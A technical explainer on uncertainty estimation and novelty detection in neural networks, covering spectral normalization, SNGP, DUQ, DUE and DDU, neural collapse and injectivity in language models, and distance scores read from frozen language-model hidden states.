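### How residual layers keep inputs apart

Write h(x) for the hidden state of input x. The feature map preserves distances if there are two positive constants L₁ and L₂ such that, for every pair of inputs,

L₁ · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖x − x′‖

The lower bound rules out feature collapse, because inputs that differ must get hidden states that differ. The upper bound stops tiny changes to the input, such as a little camera noise, from moving the hidden state a long way. Together, the two bounds form a bi-Lipschitz condition.

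Residual networks offer a simple way to meet it. Each block of such a network adds an update g(x) to its input and passes on x + g(x). Suppose that g has *Lipschitz constant* c, which means that it never stretches a distance by more than a factor of c. The difference between two outputs is (x − x′) + (g(x) − g(x′)), and the second bracket is at most c times as long as the first. If it points the opposite way, it can cancel at most a share c of the distance, and if it points the same way, it can add at most that share:

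(1 − c) · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖(x + g(x)) − (x′ + g(x′))‖ ≤ (1 + c) · ‖x − x′‖

With c below 1, the lower bound is positive, so the block cannot merge two different inputs. The bounds multiply from block to block. For c = 0.5 and three blocks, L₁ is 0.5³ = 0.125 and L₂ is 1.5³ = 3.375, so two pairs of inputs that start equally far apart can end up with distances that differ by a factor of 27. After 12 blocks, L₁ is about 0.00024 and L₂ about 130. The network still can't map two different inputs to the same point, but we can infer little from these bounds about which inputs end up close together.

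*Spectral normalization* keeps c small. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, and the matrix's largest singular value is the most it can stretch any vector. After each training step, the program estimates this value by *power iteration*, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector lines up with the direction the matrix stretches most. If the estimate exceeds a chosen limit, the program scales the matrix down to that limit. For example, with a limit of 0.9 and a largest singular value of 2, it multiplies every weight by 0.45.

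The networks in the experiments don't meet the conditions of the proof. The proof needs a constant below 1, but van Amersfoort and colleagues set the limit to 3, the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy. They also found that batch normalization, a rescaling step in most image networks, can stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12, and that the guarantee doesn't cover the steps that shrink the image between blocks. A more basic obstacle is that their network reduces a CIFAR-10 picture of 3,072 numbers to a last hidden state of 640. No continuous function can map all of a 3,072-dimensional space into 640 dimensions without merging some points. The network can therefore preserve distances at best on a smaller set of inputs, such as natural photographs, and a novel input may lie outside that set. Spectral normalization discourages collapse but doesn't guarantee that it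 won't happen.

### SNGP step by step

Liu, Lin and colleagues combined spectral normalization with a Gaussian-process output layer and called the result SNGP, for spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process. An exact Gaussian process compares every training example with every other, which for the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10 means 2.5 billion comparisons. SNGP approximates the kernel with *random features*. It multiplies the hidden state h by a fixed matrix W of random numbers, adds a fixed random vector b and takes cosines:

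Φ(x) = √(2/D) · cos(W h(x) + b)

With D features (1,024 in the experiments), the inner product of two such vectors, Φ(x)ᵀΦ(x′), is close to the kernel value for the two hidden states. The logit for class k is a weighted sum of the features, Φ(x)ᵀβₖ, much as in an ordinary output layer.

1. For each batch of examples, the program computes the logits and adjusts β and the network's weights by gradient descent. W and b stay fixed.
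2. It applies spectral normalization to the hidden layers.
3. In the last pass through the data, it builds a *precision matrix* for each class, which records how well the training examples cover each direction of Φ. With pᵢ for the predicted probability of class k on example i, the matrix is I + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) Φᵢ Φᵢᵀ, where I is the identity matrix.
4. It inverts this matrix to get the covariance Σₖ.

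For a new input, the variance of the logit is Φ(x)ᵀ Σₖ Φ(x). Suppose there are only two features, and the training examples all lie along the first and add 99 to its precision. The precision matrix then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. A new input along the first feature has a variance of 1/100, and one along the second has a variance of 1. SNGP draws several sets of logits with these variances, turns each set into probabilities and averages them. When the variance is large, the draws differ widely and the average moves towards equal probabilities for all classes. The calculation needs one pass through the network, compared with ten for an ensemble of ten networks.

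Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that random features are cosines, which don't fade with distance, so training examples also reduce the variance at inputs far from them. As the dataset grows, the variance shrinks everywhere, including in regions without data. In a one-dimensional test with a gap in the middle of the data, SNGP was suitably uncertain in the gap after 1,000 training points. After a million points, all still outside the gap, it was as certain there as it was among the data. The problem comes from the approximation rather than the true kernel, and it gets worse on the large datasets the approximation is meant for.

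### What DUQ, DUE and DDU change

Van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) slightly earlier, in the paper that named feature collapse. Its output layer stores one centre for each class, a running average of that class's transformed hidden states, and scores an input by its distance to the nearest centre. Instead of spectral normalization, DUQ adds a *two-sided gradient penalty* to the training loss, which grows when the output's rate of change with respect to the input is above or below 1. On a two-dimensional test, a one-sided penalty that penalized only rapid change did not help, since a constant function also satisfies it.

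With the two-sided penalty, DUQ's AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 pictures from photographs of house numbers rose from 0.861 to 0.927, while its accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.2%. The researchers set the penalty's weight using only familiar images, by checking how well the uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones. They call their explanation of the penalty speculative. The penalty controls change along only one direction at each point, so in principle the network could still become insensitive to change along all the others.

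DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation) keeps SNGP's spectral normalization and extends it to batch normalization. It also replaces the random features with *inducing points*, a small set of learned locations that represent the training data. Because the kernel is unchanged, its influence still fades with distance, and uncertainty in the gap stays high however many points lie outside it. Ten inducing points were enough for CIFAR-10 and made training only 3% slower than for a standard network. Van Amersfoort and colleagues also showed that a Gaussian-process layer needs a constrained feature map beneath it because the usual training objective encourages collapse, through a term that improves when hidden states lie closer together.

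In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (DDU), Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained an ordinary classifier with spectral normalization, without changing its output layer, then fitted a Gaussian distribution to each class's hidden states. DDU treats an input as novel if its hidden state lies in a region of low density. For a single class, the log of the density falls as the squared Mahalanobis distance grows. DDU is therefore close to the standard distance score, but it is computed on hidden states that training has kept apart.

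DDU also separates novelty from ambiguity. In DUQ, a handwritten digit that could be a 4 or a 9 lies between two class centres, far from both, and so looks the same as a novel input. DDU first uses the density to decide whether an input is familiar. It then measures ambiguity by the spread of the class probabilities, but only for familiar inputs. Unlike SNGP, DDU doesn't change the classifier's answer when the density is low, so something outside the network has to act on the low density.

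### Results on images and customer requests

In their first experiments, Liu, Lin and colleagues reported large gains from SNGP. They trained a Wide ResNet, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 and used the house numbers as novel inputs. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which isn't directly comparable with AUROC. SNGP reached 0.990, compared with 0.781 for the standard network and 0.964 for an ensemble of ten. Spectral normalization alone gave 0.974 and the Gaussian-process layer alone 0.976. On the harder task of detecting CIFAR-100 pictures, which come from similar sources but show other objects, SNGP scored 0.905 and the standard network 0.835. Accuracy hardly changed, at 95.9% for SNGP and 96.0% for the standard network.

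Later comparisons on the same type of network found a smaller advantage. The table gives the AUROC from two of these comparisons for distinguishing CIFAR-10 pictures from pictures of house numbers.

| Method | Van Amersfoort and colleagues | Mukhoti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.932 | 0.944 |
| DUQ | 0.940 | 0.937 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| DUE | 0.958 | not tested |
| DDU | not tested | 0.979 |
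| Ensemble of five | 0.967 | 0.977 |

In these tests SNGP is about level with an ordinary network, which suggests that much of the gain in the first paper came from a weak baseline. In each paper's comparison, the best single-network method was the one that paper proposed. In the tests by Mukhoti and colleagues, SNGP still scored higher than the standard network when CIFAR-100 pictures were the novel set, at 0.911 against 0.894. But when they trained on CIFAR-100 and used another set of small photographs as the novel set, SNGP scored 0.789, the standard network 0.815 and DDU 0.831.

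For language, Liu and colleagues used CLINC, a collection of requests to a digital assistant. It has 150 kinds of request that the assistant can handle and 1,500 requests that fit none of them. They fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer language model from Google, only on requests the assistant can handle. The standard version separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.897. Spectral normalization raised this to 0.922, the Gaussian-process layer to 0.941 and both together to 0.969. The 1,500 requests were new only relative to the fine-tuning data, since BERT's pretraining data probably included similar ones.

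Such uncertainty might help decide which medical cases to pass to an expert. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained DUE on about 750 records derived from a programme for infants, to predict how much each child would benefit from treatment. When they passed a random 10% of the cases to an imagined expert, the typical error on the rest was 0.91. It was 0.48 when they instead passed on the 10% with the highest uncertainty. In the same test, the error of an ensemble of five networks fell from 1.14 to 0.76.

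### Distance and meaning

All of these methods assume that distance between inputs reflects a difference that matters. Liu and colleagues state their definition for any "suitable" distance, such as one that measures how similar two sentences are in meaning, but spectral normalization uses ordinary straight-line distance between lists of numbers. Shifting a photograph of a striped shirt by a few pixels changes a large share of those numbers without changing anything important, while a small tumour on a scan changes only a few. With text, the distances also depend on the vectors the language model has learned for words. If "safe" and "unsafe" start with similar vectors, a feature map that preserves distances will keep them similar.

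Liu and colleagues reply that the two bounds together favour meaningful distances, because the upper bound suppresses the network's response to pixel noise and the lower bound keeps it sensitive to real changes. But both bounds apply equally to a change of shirt and a change of diagnosis. Any preference for meaningful changes has to come from the labels, which train the network only to separate the training classes.

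Postels and colleagues suspect that this mismatch explains one of their results. They trained DUQ, SNGP and DDU on handwritten digits with constraints of varying strength, then tested them on rotated digits. Stronger constraints did not reliably improve the uncertainty estimates of these methods, but they did for a rival method that must be able to reconstruct the image from its hidden states and so doesn't depend on any choice of distance. For that method, the rank correlation between the strength of the constraint and the quality of the uncertainty estimates was 0.96.

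In their main experiment, they corrupted test images with noise, blur and other distortions, and tested how well each method's uncertainty separated the network's wrong answers from its right ones. This measures whether uncertainty predicts mistakes, not whether it detects novelty. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.782 for an ordinary network's class probabilities, 0.833 for SNGP, 0.773 for DUQ, 0.673 for DDU and 0.850 for an ensemble. In simulated driving scenes with changing light and rain, where the network labels every pixel, SNGP (0.853) was no better than the ordinary network (0.854), and DDU was worse than chance (0.467).

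DDU is thus among the best of these methods at detecting novelty and the worst at predicting error. This is possible because novel inputs don't always cause errors. A wet street at dusk has low density because it differs from the sunny streets in the training data, but the network may still label most of it correctly. Hidden states also carry plenty of information unrelated to whether an answer is right. SNGP predicts error better, probably because its uncertainty comes from the predicted probabilities and so reflects the boundary between classes as well as distance. Users therefore need different scores for deciding when to distrust an answer and for detecting when conditions have changed.

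### Whether preserved distances cause the improvement

Spectral normalization also acts as a general constraint on a network's weights, and many kinds of constraint reduce overfitting. Better uncertainty after spectral normalization therefore doesn't prove that distances matter. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test using inputs from 13 real tables of data and target values generated by known random processes. They could then calculate how uncertain a model should be at each point, given its training data, and rank-correlate each method's epistemic uncertainty with the correct uncertainty.

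They trained eight kinds of network in three ways: normally, with spectral normalization, and with strong *weight decay*, a standard method that pulls all weights towards zero. To measure distance preservation, they calculated the rank correlation between input distances and hidden-state distances for the closest quarter of all input pairs. Spectral normalization raised this correlation by 0.21 on average, and weight decay by 0.01. For the four methods that estimate uncertainty from a single network, spectral normalization also improved the match with the true uncertainty by 0.10 to 0.11, while weight decay improved it by at most about half as much.

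Spectral normalization also cut the networks' prediction error by 43% on average, against 17% for weight decay, but better predictions didn't fully explain the gain for two of the four methods. Both use a *Laplace approximation*, the technique behind SNGP's precision matrix. With these methods, networks that improved more at preserving distances also improved more at tracking the spread of plausible answers. Once the researchers accounted for changes in distance preservation and accuracy, spectral normalization had no remaining effect. For the other two methods, the gains had no clear link to distances. Ensembles didn't benefit at all, since they get their uncertainty from disagreement between networks.

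With normal training, deeper networks preserved distances worse, and for the Laplace methods, spectral normalization helped more as depth increased. Wizgall and colleagues suggest that spectral normalization might therefore matter more in larger networks. Their networks had at most four residual blocks and took short rows of numbers as input, so this remains a guess for models with a hundred layers.

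The same study shows a kind of novelty that distance can't detect. The researchers trained each method on chemical measurements of white wines and used red wines as the novel inputs. A version of SNGP adapted to predict numbers separated the two with an AUROC of 0.976. Mahalanobis distance on the eleven measurements themselves did slightly better, at 0.982, so the network had added nothing. The researchers then selected red and white wines that were equally far from the training data. The reds still had unusual combinations of measurements, such as low sulfur dioxide with high acidity, and a classifier given labelled examples of both could separate them with an AUROC of 0.954. SNGP's AUROC fell to 0.547, and the best of the methods trained only on white wines, an ensemble, reached 0.666.

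The researchers calculated that the true uncertainty was 1.36 times as high for the matched reds as for the matched whites, but SNGP's estimate for the reds was only 0.85 times its estimate for the whites. The exact figures are unreliable because they come from one pair of datasets with about 134 wines of each colour. But we should expect a distance score to fail in this way when familiar ingredients occur in a new combination.

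### Transformers and attention

Transformers also consist of residual blocks of the form x + g(x), but the proof that spectral normalization bounds g doesn't cover attention, the operation by which a transformer brings information from one token into another. The proof applies to layers that multiply their input by a matrix and then apply a simple function to each number, whereas attention multiplies parts of its input by each other.

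A small example shows the difficulty. Let each token be a single number, and let a token's update be a weighted average of all the tokens, with weights proportional to the exponential of the product of the two tokens. Take three tokens, 0, t and −t. For the first, every product is zero, so the weights are equal and the update is 0. Now move the first token from 0 to a tiny number ε. The weight on t rises, the weight on −t falls, and the update becomes approximately

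ε · (2t² + 1) / 3

The stretching factor is 1 for t = 1, 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100. It has no upper limit, so dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant. Spectral normalization doesn't help, because every weight matrix in this example is the number 1. Transformers usually rescale hidden states before attention, which limits how large t can get, and a bound may hold over the values that occur in practice. But the argument above rules out collapse only if that bound is below 1. The gains with BERT are therefore an experimental result that the theory doesn't guarantee.

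Plex, a 2022 Google project, applied related techniques, including Gaussian-process output layers and efficient forms of ensembling, to larger pretrained transformers for images and text. A Gaussian-process output layer can lower a model's confidence when the hidden state is unusual, but it can't recover a difference between inputs if earlier layers have removed it.

SNGP is harder to apply to models that generate text than to classifiers. As first described, it keeps a separate matrix of 1,024 × 1,024 numbers for each class. A language model chooses among perhaps 100,000 tokens, so its output layer would need about 100 billion numbers unless the tokens shared a matrix. It is also less clear what the uncertainty would mean. A weather chatbot can treat a strange request as a reason to abstain, but sampling from an even spread over all possible next tokens produces gibberish. The reference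 data would be the pretraining collection, so the weakness of random features with very large datasets would also apply.

### Reading an earlier layer instead

Spectral normalization has to be present during training, which makes it of little use for a model that already exists. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* proposes to leave the network as it is and look for an earlier layer that hasn't collapsed. The method computes two numbers for each layer from familiar data. One is the share of the total variance in the hidden states that lies within classes:

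collapse ratio = (variance within classes) / (total variance)

A layer counts as collapsed if this ratio is below 0.2. The other number is the accuracy of a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class mean. Among the layers that haven't collapsed, the method picks the one with the highest accuracy, compresses its hidden states and fits class distributions to them, as DDU does.

A ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 shows why this can work. With spectral normalization, the ratio stayed above 0.2 until the final layer. Without it, collapse came earlier, but several of the layers before the collapse classified about as well as the final layer. The ordinary network had therefore computed a usable representation in its earlier layers and discarded part of it in later ones.

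Using an earlier layer helped VGG-16 most clearly. This is an older image network without residual blocks, so the argument for spectral normalization doesn't apply to it. After training on handwritten digits, its last hidden state distinguished digits from pictures of clothing with an AUROC of 0.93, and an earlier layer scored 1.0 after rounding. For a ResNet-18, the last layer, the version with spectral normalization and the version with the earlier layer all scored 0.99, so the test was too easy to show a difference between them. On CIFAR-10, using the earlier layer reduced the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy from 2.3 to 0.5 percentage points, while spectral normalization left it at 2.2. Accuracy with the earlier layer fell from 96.0% to 95.8%.

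The selection rule is limited because both numbers describe only familiar classes. A layer may preserve plenty of variation among cats, such as pose and lighting, and still lack whatever distinguishes a cat from an animal the network has never seen. The rule also depends on class labels, which a model trained to predict text doesn't have. But reading an earlier layer requires no special training, and researchers can try it on any model whose hidden states are available.

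## What language models keep and what they discard

Language models are classifiers too, but their classes are the possible next tokens, usually tens of thousands. Predicting the next token depends on many more distinctions than sorting pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks. To continue a story, for example, a model may need the characters' names, the tense and the last few events, so training is less likely to discard them. We should therefore expect milder feature collapse than in image classifiers. But training does little to separate contexts that have the same likely continuation, and a novel context can share its likely continuation with a familiar one.

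*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) derived this merging mathematically by assuming, for simplicity, that training can place each context's hidden state anywhere. In a certain subspace, contexts with the same set of possible next tokens collapse together. "Two plus two is" and "The number of wheels on a car is" might merge in that subspace and still differ outside it. Experiments on synthetic and small real datasets agreed with the derivation. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) proves a related result for the vectors of single tokens. Two tokens that occur in exactly the same contexts get the same vector, while meaningful differences in context keep tokens apart.

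In every layer but the last, a hidden state affects later predictions as well as the next one, because later tokens draw on it through attention. Training can therefore favor different hidden states for two contexts that lead to the same next token but different text after it.

### Neural collapse with tokens as classes

In neural collapse, which appears in image classifiers late in training, hidden states bunch around evenly spread class means. When the collapse is complete, each class's output weights also line up with its mean, and the classifier in effect picks the class with the nearest mean.

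Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list four conditions under which researchers normally see neural collapse, and language modeling meets none of them. The number of classes should exceed the number of dimensions in the hidden state by at most one, but in language modeling the classes are tokens, and vocabularies are far larger than that. The classes should be equally common, but some tokens are vastly more frequent than others. Each context should have one correct next token, but over half the sequences in the stories they used begin with "Once upon a time", and only three-quarters of those continue with a comma. Finally, training should continue past zero error, but developers of language models stop long before reaching it.

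Wu and Papyan measured collapse anyway. They trained small models, of 3.4 to 205 million parameters, on TinyStories, a synthetic collection of children's stories with 29,233 distinct tokens. They sorted the final hidden states by the token that actually came next and computed a mean μ and a variance σ² for each token. A standard measure compares the spread within two classes, c and c′, with the distance between their means:

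V(c, c′) = (σ_c² + σ_c′²) / (2 · ‖μ_c − μ_c′‖²)

This measure is 0 when collapse is complete. Larger models and models trained for longer had lower values on a version of it, and models with lower values predicted unseen text better. None of the models collapsed completely.

Their version divides by the squared distance a second time, so it depends on the length of the vectors. If every hidden state doubles in length, V stays the same, but their version falls to a quarter. The class means did get longer in wider models, so part of the trend may reflect length alone. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) reports that the same extra factor produced a spurious trend in an earlier version of that work. With the standard measure, Abrahao found no consistent change with model size across 14 models.

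### A lower bound on the spread

Abrahao ran Wikipedia text through models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Abrahao then took the hidden states from the second-to-last layer and clustered the token means into ten categories. This divides the total variance exactly into three parts, and the table gives their shares for five of the models.

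| Model | Among contexts with the same next token | Among tokens within a category | Among categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 Small | 90.5% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% |

The first share would be zero under complete neural collapse. It was 79–91% in every model except GPT-2 XL, whose category means lie almost on a line. The shares barely changed when Abrahao extended the analysis from about 500 tokens to more than 24,000.

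Some of this spread is unavoidable. Take a category of two tokens, a and b, and let q be the probability that the model gives to a when it has to choose between them. The model computes q from the projection of the hidden state onto u, the difference between the two tokens' output weights. Let R be an upper limit on the length of u, q̄ the average of q over contexts, and I the information that the context provides about the choice. The spread D of the hidden states, which is their average squared distance from their mean, then satisfies

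D ≥ 16 · q̄ · (1 − q̄) · I / R²

The proof has three steps. First, if the context is informative, q must vary between contexts with a variance of at least q̄(1 − q̄)I. Second, the curve that turns a projection into a probability has a slope of at most 1/4, so the variance of the projection must be at least 16 times that of q. Third, projecting onto a vector of length at most R multiplies the spread of the hidden states by at most R².

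Suppose the tokens are "he" and "she", and the model gives "he" a probability of 0.9 in half the contexts and 0.1 in the other half. Then q̄ is 0.5 and I is 0.368 (in natural units), so for R = 1 the spread must be at least 1.47. This bound is loose, because producing these probabilities requires projections of about +2.2 and −2.2, which have a spread of 4.83. For R = 10 the bound drops to 0.015, because large output weights can produce the same probabilities from nearly identical hidden states. Weight decay discourages such large weights.

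Abrahao proved the bound only for categories of two tokens and conjectured a version for larger ones. In a test on 286 pairs of tokens from four models, the variance of the projection always exceeded the bound, by a median factor of 21. The variance also tended to be larger for pairs where the context was more informative, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

The bound rules out complete collapse wherever the choice between two tokens depends on context, but it explains little of the 79–91%. That share did not correlate with the information I, although the much smaller spread among token means within a category did, with rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.85 when there were more than ten categories. Abrahao plausibly interprets the rest as context that the model stores for its other predictions, but the bound doesn't prove this.

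The bound guarantees only that a model keeps differences between contexts that affect its next-token probabilities. If a strange context leads to the same probabilities as a familiar one, the bound allows both to have the same hidden state. Hidden states vary widely among contexts with the same next token. This leaves room for them to encode other differences, but it also means that familiar states are widely scattered, which makes an unusual one harder to spot.

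The shares also change during training. In the Pythia models, the share among categories peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand steps, fell to 5–7%, and then partly recovered in four of the six sizes that Abrahao followed. OLMo-2-1B, from another model family, showed a similar pattern and met three of the four criteria Abrahao had set in advance. Abrahao suggests that novelty scores may therefore behave differently on half-trained and finished models, but did not test this.

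### Different prompts get different hidden states

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that a transformer language model is almost surely *injective*, which means that two different prompts never get the same hidden state at their last token. This is true of the model as a whole even though many of its parts can lose information about the prompt. For example, the normalization step gives very nearly the same output for a vector and for twice that vector.

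The theorem applies to text-generating transformers with a finite vocabulary and a limited prompt length. It holds if the network's functions are analytic (a strong form of smoothness), the initial weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, and training takes a finite number of gradient steps of size below 1.

The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the model's weights. This function is analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has zero probability of hitting. It isn't zero everywhere, because some weights separate the prompts, such as those with an attention head that attends almost only to the first token where they differ. Random initial weights therefore separate them too. A gradient step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't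 squeeze it into the zero-probability set, so the prompts stay separate during training. Since the number of possible prompts is finite, the result holds for all pairs at once. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the result from hidden states to the model's output probabilities.

Nikolaou and colleagues also tested for collisions by comparing about five billion pairs of prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and computer code. No two hidden states were within a millionth of each other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 in the last. They then wrote a program that recovers a prompt from the hidden states at all of its positions by trying candidate tokens one position at a time. On GPT-2 Small, it reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error.

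A unique hidden state doesn't show that a prompt is novel. The theorem holds even before training, so a network with random weights also gives every prompt its own hidden state. Almost every long prompt is also new in the sense that nobody has typed exactly those words before. Uniqueness guarantees only that the hidden state contains as much information as the prompt, and the prompt alone doesn't show what the model was trained on.

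### Long sequences that become nearly identical

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, proved a result that seems to contradict injectivity. When the last token of a sequence is repeated once more, the final hidden states of the original and extended sequences become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows. This happens because attention computes a weighted average over the tokens, and one more copy of a token changes that average less and less. The proof requires that the effect of a token's position fades with distance. Without the repeated token, the hidden states need not converge, because each token's own vector also passes directly from layer to layer.

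The researchers measured the effect in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. They asked it to count the ones in a sequence of ones and compared its hidden states with those for a sequence one digit longer. At about 50 digits, the difference was close to the smallest the number format could represent. The difference shrank more slowly when the digits varied. When they asked the model to copy a long string of ones, adding a comma after every third digit kept the hidden states well apart. They also tested Gemini 1.5, a larger model, on a string of ones that ended in a zero. From about 300 digits on, it wrongly gave the last digit as one.

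Repeated digits are an extreme case, but Barbero and colleagues also describe a more general loss called *over-squashing*. Everything the model uses to predict the next token has to pass into the last token's hidden state. They derived an upper limit on how much that hidden state can change when an earlier token changes. The limit is a sum over all the paths from the earlier token to the last one, each weighted by the attention along it. Tokens near the beginning have more paths and so more chances to influence the result. The derivation treats attention as fixed, although it changes with the input. Still, it suggests that one strange sentence in a long ordinary document might barely affect the last hidden state, especially if later tokens attend to it only weakly. A detector that reads only that hidden state could then miss the sentence.

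How much is lost depends on the architecture. In *The Devil is in the Spectrum*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) added a second path beside attention that passes on averages of nearby tokens, using wider windows in deeper layers. On a test of finding information in long texts, their model kept 83% accuracy at eight times its training length. Two other modified forms of attention scored about 30 and 50 percentage points lower.

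### Distinct, but not by a usable margin

The two theorems are compatible because hidden states can be distinct but still too close to tell apart. Suppose a hidden state is a single number, the average of a sequence of one 0 followed by ones. For n digits, the average is (n − 1)/n. Adding another 1 raises it by 1/(n(n + 1)), which is always positive, so in exact arithmetic no two lengths give the same hidden state.

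Computers round these averages, however, and the common format bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 1/256 between 0.5 and 1. For sequences of 10 and 11 digits, the averages are 0.900 and 0.909, which round to 230/256 and 233/256. For 50 and 51 digits, they are 0.9800 and 0.9804, which both round to 251/256, so a program that reads the rounded number can't distinguish these two sequences.

Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem assumes exact arithmetic, and their test prompts were mostly ordinary text and code rather than long repetitions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) measured how far apart the hidden states of different prompts are in Llama 3 and Qwen models. Rounding the hidden states to 8 bits produced no collisions, and rounding to 4 bits produced a few, mostly in deeper layers. For the pairs that were hardest to separate, the distance between hidden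 states divided by the number of differing tokens shrank as prompts got longer. Von Strauss also found that distances grow from layer to layer mainly because the vectors get longer, and that they stay about the same when corrected for vector length. The increase from 0.001 to 0.620 in Llama-3.1-8B is therefore not evidence that later layers separate prompts better.

Even without rounding, an unusual detail can be hard to detect if its effect on the hidden state is small compared with the variation among familiar inputs. Suppose the detail shifts one number in the hidden state by 0.0004, while harmless changes of wording make that number vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the values with and without the detail both follow bell curves with that standard deviation, a detector that reads this number has an AUROC of 0.502. Injectivity doesn't guarantee that the shift will be large enough,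 relative to this variation, to detect.

It also doesn't guarantee that the model uses the differences. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) identified, at a middle layer of each of ten models, the 128 directions to which the model's predictions were most sensitive. Prompts differed along these directions about as much as expected for 128 random directions. In a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, that is √(128/4096), or about 18% of the distance between prompts. Most of the difference between prompts therefore lies in directions where a small change has less effect on the next token. The estimate is rough for the larger models, because the 128 directions changed with the sample of text.

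### Sparser hidden states on harder inputs

If novel inputs changed the overall shape of a hidden state, a detector might not need to know where the familiar ones lie. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, studied one such property, *sparsity*, the degree to which a few large numbers dominate the rest. Their main measure, Top-k Energy, adds up the squares of the largest k% of the numbers in a hidden state h, ignoring their signs, and divides by the sum of all the squares:

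S(h) = (sum of hᵢ² over the largest k%) / (sum of all hᵢ²)

With k = 10, a hidden state of ten equal numbers scores 0.1, and one with a 3 and nine 1s scores 9/18 = 0.5. Doubling every number leaves the score unchanged, so it doesn't measure the shrinking of hidden states that Kang and colleagues found in image classifiers.

Jin and colleagues applied the measure to the last token's final hidden state in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, and made the task harder in four ways:

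- They compared mathematics problems at different levels of difficulty.
- They raised the number of options in multiple-choice questions from 10 to 15 and then to 20, with the question unchanged.
- They gave the model a passage that contradicted what it had learned in training.
- They lengthened the text around a question from about 8,000 tokens to 64,000.

Sparsity rose with difficulty in all four cases. A contradictory passage, for example, raised Top-5% Energy by about 0.06. The effect appeared mainly in the last layer, with little change in the middle ones.

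Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is consistent across datasets but weak for single inputs. On one set of mathematics problems, the correlation between sparsity and the five difficulty levels was above 0.89, but this figure probably comes from comparing the averages for each level. On another set, with 10,000 problems, the probability of seeing such a trend by chance was below 10⁻¹¹⁷. With that many problems, a correlation of only about 0.23 is enough to produce a probability that low, and difficulty would then account for about 5% of the variation in sparsity. The researchers also used sparsity to choose worked examples of matching difficulty for each problem. Accuracy on 500 problems was 76.6%, compared with 75.2% for an existing method, a difference of seven problems.

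The September 2026 version of the paper presents difficulty as its subject, which fits the four tests better than the distribution shift mentioned in the title. Adding ten more wrong options makes a familiar kind of question harder without making it much more novel. A contradictory passage may be novel in some sense, but it also makes the right answer less clear.

Jin and colleagues came closer to testing novelty by training small transformers from scratch on artificial facts and rules for combining them, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. After 2,500 training steps, the average Top-10% Energy of their largest model (1.34 billion parameters) was 45.67% for facts it had memorised, 45.86% for new conclusions from familiar combinations of rules, and 46.22% for combinations unlike those in training. The smaller models showed no clear pattern.

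They attribute the result to how training proceeds. Top-5% Energy on a fixed set of training examples rose from 0.275 to about 0.318 in the first 1,300 steps, then fell back to 0.278 by step 5,000, while accuracy stayed high. In their account, a model first relies on a few strong features and later spreads familiar patterns over many features, but never does this for unfamiliar patterns.

But accuracy fell along with familiarity, from 81% to 63% and then 38%. For each percentage point of lost accuracy, Top-10% Energy rose by about 0.011 percentage points in the first step and 0.014 in the second. If novelty had an effect of its own, the second rate should be clearly higher than the first, but it is only slightly higher. Separating novelty from difficulty would require unfamiliar but easy inputs, such as a simple question about an invented animal, and Jin and colleagues did not test any.

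## Distance scores read from a frozen language model

Few users of a large language model can retrain it, but anyone who runs an open model can compute a distance score from its hidden states. The model stays *frozen*, meaning its weights do not change. Most of these methods use no examples of novelty, so their results show how much novelty a detector can find without knowing in advance what to look for.

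### From reference texts to a score

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Collect reference texts that represent familiar input.
2. Run them through the model and save every token's hidden state at one layer, often the last.
3. Combine each text's hidden states into one vector, usually by averaging them (*mean pooling*). Some researchers use the last token's hidden state instead.
4. Compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of these vectors.
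5. Process a new text in the same way and compute its squared Mahalanobis distance from μ. Flag the text if the distance is above a threshold, such as the value that only 1% of spare reference texts exceed.

Estimating the covariance matrix takes the most data. Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, has hidden states of 2,560 numbers, so the matrix has about 3.3 million distinct entries and has no inverse unless there are more than 2,560 reference texts. Programs therefore add a small constant to its diagonal, which also stops directions in which the reference texts hardly vary from dominating the distance.

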